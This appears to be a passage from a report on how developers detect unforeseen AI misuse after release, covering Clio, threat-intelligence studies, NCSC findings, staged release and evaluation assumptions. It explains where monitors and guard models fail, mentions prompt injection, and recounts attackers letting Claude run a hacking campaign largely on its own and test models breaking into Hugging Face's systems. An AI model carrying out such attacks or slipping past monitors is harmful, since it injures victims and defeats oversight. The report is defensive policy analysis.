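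In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Anthropic accepted that its testers could not have foreseen every risk, so it ran Clio on conversations in which Claude used this ability. Tamkin and colleagues report that this helped Anthropic improve its safeguards and act against some accounts, but they don't name a harmful use that nobody had expected. When they used Clio before the 2024 American elections, most of the activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already banned. So there is little public evidence that Clio finds harms that nobody had listed in advance.

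There is better evidence that studying use after release finds gaps in existing safeguards. For example, Anthropic's automatic filters often missed requests to translate sexually explicit material, and they sometimes wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful.

Rare uses are harder to find. To protect privacy, Clio normally discards small groups of conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy protections, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of the cut-off. A use that appears once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a million, so Clio would discard its group. A sample of five million should contain about 50 cases and would cost about $2,440 to analyze at Clio's 2024 rate of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so money is not the main obstacle. Clio would still have to put those 50 in the same group,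 and an analyst would have to notice that group among thousands of others. Anthropic drops the size limit for safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is still not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves, so an evaluator who relied on that research would have given these uses too little attention.

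The pilot's results depended on how the researchers worded their questions, and the researchers couldn't read the conversations to check whether Claude had sorted them properly. They practised on a public collection of chats, but people in that collection used AI more casually than Claude's users did, and some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories with Claude's users.

Developers could judge this kind of analysis by how many items a person has to review before finding the first real problem, the measure *Hodoscope* uses for monitoring agents.

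### What developers and the NCSC have found

Developers also investigate accounts they suspect of misuse, and publish some of what they learn in threat-intelligence reports. In an October report, OpenAI (2025) said that the hackers it had caught were following well-known methods. It found no evidence that its models had given them new offensive capabilities.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared these users' actions with MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' known tactics and techniques. About two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move through a network they had already broken into. All 13,873 recorded actions fitted an existing ATT&CK category.

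The study's design made this result likely, so it is weaker evidence against novelty than it looks. Guru and colleagues chose these accounts because they had enough detail to map the users' techniques onto ATT&CK, and then searched summaries of each account for ATT&CK techniques. They could easily have overlooked activity that did not resemble any of these.

Their most dangerous case was a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers had connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools and let it carry out most of the operation, including deciding what to do next. They used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users did, but received the maximum risk score of 100. ATT&CK had a category for each technique but none for an AI system that chained them together. The strategy was not new to AI evaluators, who had been testing whether models could hack on their own since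 at least 2024.

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to Martin's (2026) summary, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers were running software designed for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Compared with people working without these tools, the software was faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run. But the NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

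### Whether familiar misuse matters more

These findings give developers and their customers good reason to deal with familiar attacks first. A company with an exposed password will gain more from changing it than from trying to imagine unusual threats. The NCSC's evidence also depends less on developers' filters, because organisations in several sectors had reported the attacks themselves. The findings broadly match an earlier NCSC forecast that AI would improve existing techniques up to 2027 rather than create new kinds of attack.

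The people and programs that monitor a model's use recognise known patterns most easily. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 cases of misuse are familiar and 50 are of a new kind. If monitors catch 60% of the familiar cases and 6% of the new ones, they will find 570 familiar cases and 3 new ones. New kinds of misuse would make up about 0.5% of the cases in a threat report, though their true share is 5%.

The filters can cause this gap. Many developers use guard models, which read a conversation and classify it as safe or unsafe according to a written policy. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that guard models are often tied to their list of categories. The ones it tested had no category for prompt injection failures, in which a model follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page or document.

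The attacks the NCSC described were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. It warned that future tools might be stealthier, and stealthy attacks would be less likely to appear in its evidence.

An attack can become more serious without being a new kind of attack. Hobbyist drones let many more people bomb from the air, although the idea already existed. The NCSC likewise said that the attackers' tools contributed to "an uplift in capability", although they exploited familiar weaknesses. In December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), so the pattern it saw in November may not last.

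Familiar misuse appears to have caused most of the cyber harm that people noticed in 2025 and 2026. This is useful for deciding what to fix first, but it is much weaker evidence about how many unlisted uses exist, especially in fields where victims may never learn that anyone used AI.

### Incident reports

Victims and bystanders can see consequences that a developer can't. Hospital staff may notice that patients are getting worse while the developer sees only ordinary-looking chats. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends using what hospitals and developers learn to set priorities for the next round of evaluation, but warns that they may find it hard to share data.

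*CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a method for monitoring AI risks, points out that not all incidents are noticed and fewer still are formally reported. Users may lack a record of the conversation that would help them work out what went wrong. Public databases also have gaps. OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026), an incident monitor entry, summarises a news article about a warning, and a use that no journalist has heard of can't enter a database this way.

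The form's design also matters. If the baking committee's form offered only the boxes "wrong advice", "rude" and "too slow", nobody would report the biscuits. The form should also ask what the person was trying to do and what surprised them, with space to write an answer.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can give a model to a small group and watch how they use it before releasing it to everyone. Guru and colleagues describe Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic studied the hacking abilities of its most capable model before offering it to the public. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) says the company wants defenders to have the most powerful tools first. By then Anthropic was extending the project to about 150 more organisations.

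If each of those organisations had 20 people using the model, there would be 3,000 users. The chance that at least one of them would think of a use that occurs to one person in 10,000 is about 26%. With 100,000 users, it would be almost certain. The true chance in the smaller group could be lower, because security teams are looking for software flaws and may not look for other uses, such as defrauding pensioners. Each new stage should therefore bring in different kinds of users as well as more of them.

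Staged release can only delay wider access. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos are likely to spread, and points to similar systems from OpenAI and a Chinese security company. The delay is valuable if the developer uses it to fix the problems that the first users find.

### When to test again

Test results go out of date when the model or its surroundings change. UK AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had already assessed, on two simulated cyberattacks. It completed the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A developer that tested only when it launched a model under a new name would have missed these results.

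Sensible reasons to test again include:

- a new version of the same model
- a new tool, source of data or permission
- a new group of users, or a large fall in price
- better software or prompts from people outside the company
- a use that turns up in monitoring and that no test covers

A developer can schedule the first three because it makes those changes itself, but it has to watch for the other two. In the spying campaign, the attackers connected their own tools to Claude, so a rule that required new tests only when Anthropic added a tool would not have helped.

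Once a use turns up in monitoring, the developer should add it to the tests for later models. In response to findings by Guru and colleagues, Anthropic updated its filters and started developing ways to detect attacks in which a model carries out many steps by itself.

### What monitoring cannot catch

These methods work best when the developer runs the model on its own computers. A developer can't withdraw open weights or see what people do with them, and the NCSC found attackers using open models. Resellers also hide the real user behind someone else's account.

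A developer may see only part of how its own service is used. Anthropic left business customers out of the 2026 pilot. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic runs Clio on some business traffic for safety investigations, but excludes certain organisations whose data it has agreed not to keep.

People also do things outside the chat. The beginner could have asked the chatbot only to tidy up the old results, then spotted the empty class without its help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that malicious users typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several models for different parts of an operation. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America with ChatGPT's help. Its local staff apparently did real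 research without knowing who they worked for. The conversations alone would have shown OpenAI only part of such an operation.

Harms that develop slowly are also easy to miss. *Alignment Plausibility* observes that monitoring focuses on acute and visible dangers, such as suicide, and rarely tracks people's psychological health across many conversations.

The most serious limit is that monitoring only detects what has already happened. Suppose 10,000 people would each use a new fraud to steal £1,000. A developer that notices and blocks it after 50 cases limits the loss to £50,000 instead of £10 million. But if the first person to find a use can cause the whole £10 million of damage in one attack, the developer can only block later attempts. Learning from use is therefore a poor way to manage a possible catastrophe, though it works well for frequent, small harms.

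### Preparing without knowing the route

Some precautions work even if nobody identifies the dangerous use in advance. CSIS recommends investing in surveillance for biological threats and in vaccines, treatments and manufacturing that can adapt quickly. A factory that can switch to a new vaccine is useful whether an outbreak was caused by a terrorist using an AI model or spread naturally from an animal. In cybersecurity, backups and tight control of passwords limit the damage from many attacks, including some that nobody has thought of.

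Recovery can also improve. After OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

The baking committee could wait a week before paying out prize money and use that time to investigate odd results. This would help with neglected classes, bribed judges and shop-bought biscuits.

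Preparedness still requires knowing what needs protecting. A government can prepare for outbreaks without listing every way one could start, but preparations such as vaccines won't help against a new kind of fraud. Some harms also happen too quickly for anyone to respond, so preparation reduces the need to foresee every route to harm but doesn't eliminate it.

### Stating the assumptions behind a test

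Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, leaving out anything that would teach attackers a new method. Outside experts would then review the justifications. If a developer failed to publish the assumptions or justify them adequately, regulators could stop the model's development and some of its uses.

For an existing model, the main assumptions are that the threat list is complete enough, that the proxy tasks measure the right skills, and that the testers drew out the model's abilities. Forecasts about future models require other assumptions, for example that the developer is tracking everything that could make its models more capable.

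The proposal would make gaps like the missing rye biscuit class easier for outsiders to spot. But Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, particularly for systems that act on their own, so a strict regulator might halt work on the most capable models. A regulator unwilling to go that far could still require developers to list their assumptions. Developers might respond with vague statements, so the rules should also require them to say what evidence would prove each assumption wrong.

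A developer whose model had failed every test of helping with online fraud might publish something like this:

> We conclude that releasing this model will not greatly increase online fraud by people who use it through our service. We make no claim about the model acting on its own. Our conclusion rests on five assumptions. The first is that our list covers the main ways a fraudster would use the model. Two teams working separately found 25 uses in total, and we estimate from the overlap that they missed about five. Both teams were software engineers, so the true number is probably higher. A fraud that is not on our list would count against this assumption. The second is that a model that fails our tasks cannot help much with fraud. Most frauds on our list need a long conversation, and the model lost track of its story in all 50 attempts. We have not justified this assumption for frauds that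 need only one message. The third is that fraudsters cannot get much more out of the model than we did when we gave it web access, removed its safety training and trained it on successful examples. We will withdraw this assumption if anyone outside the company gets the model to complete a task that it failed for us. The fourth is that access will stay as it is. We have not published the weights, and we will repeat the tests before we change the model or let it make payments. The fifth is that we would notice a new kind of fraud before it became common. We group a sample of conversations every week, but we cannot see those of some business customers, who account for 30% of use. Reports from banks of a common fraud that we had missed would prove this assumption wrong.

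An outside reviewer should reject the conclusion because of the second assumption, since one convincing email can be enough to defraud someone. Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, the developer could then claim only that the model had failed these particular tests. To claim more, it would have to test whether the model can write such an email.
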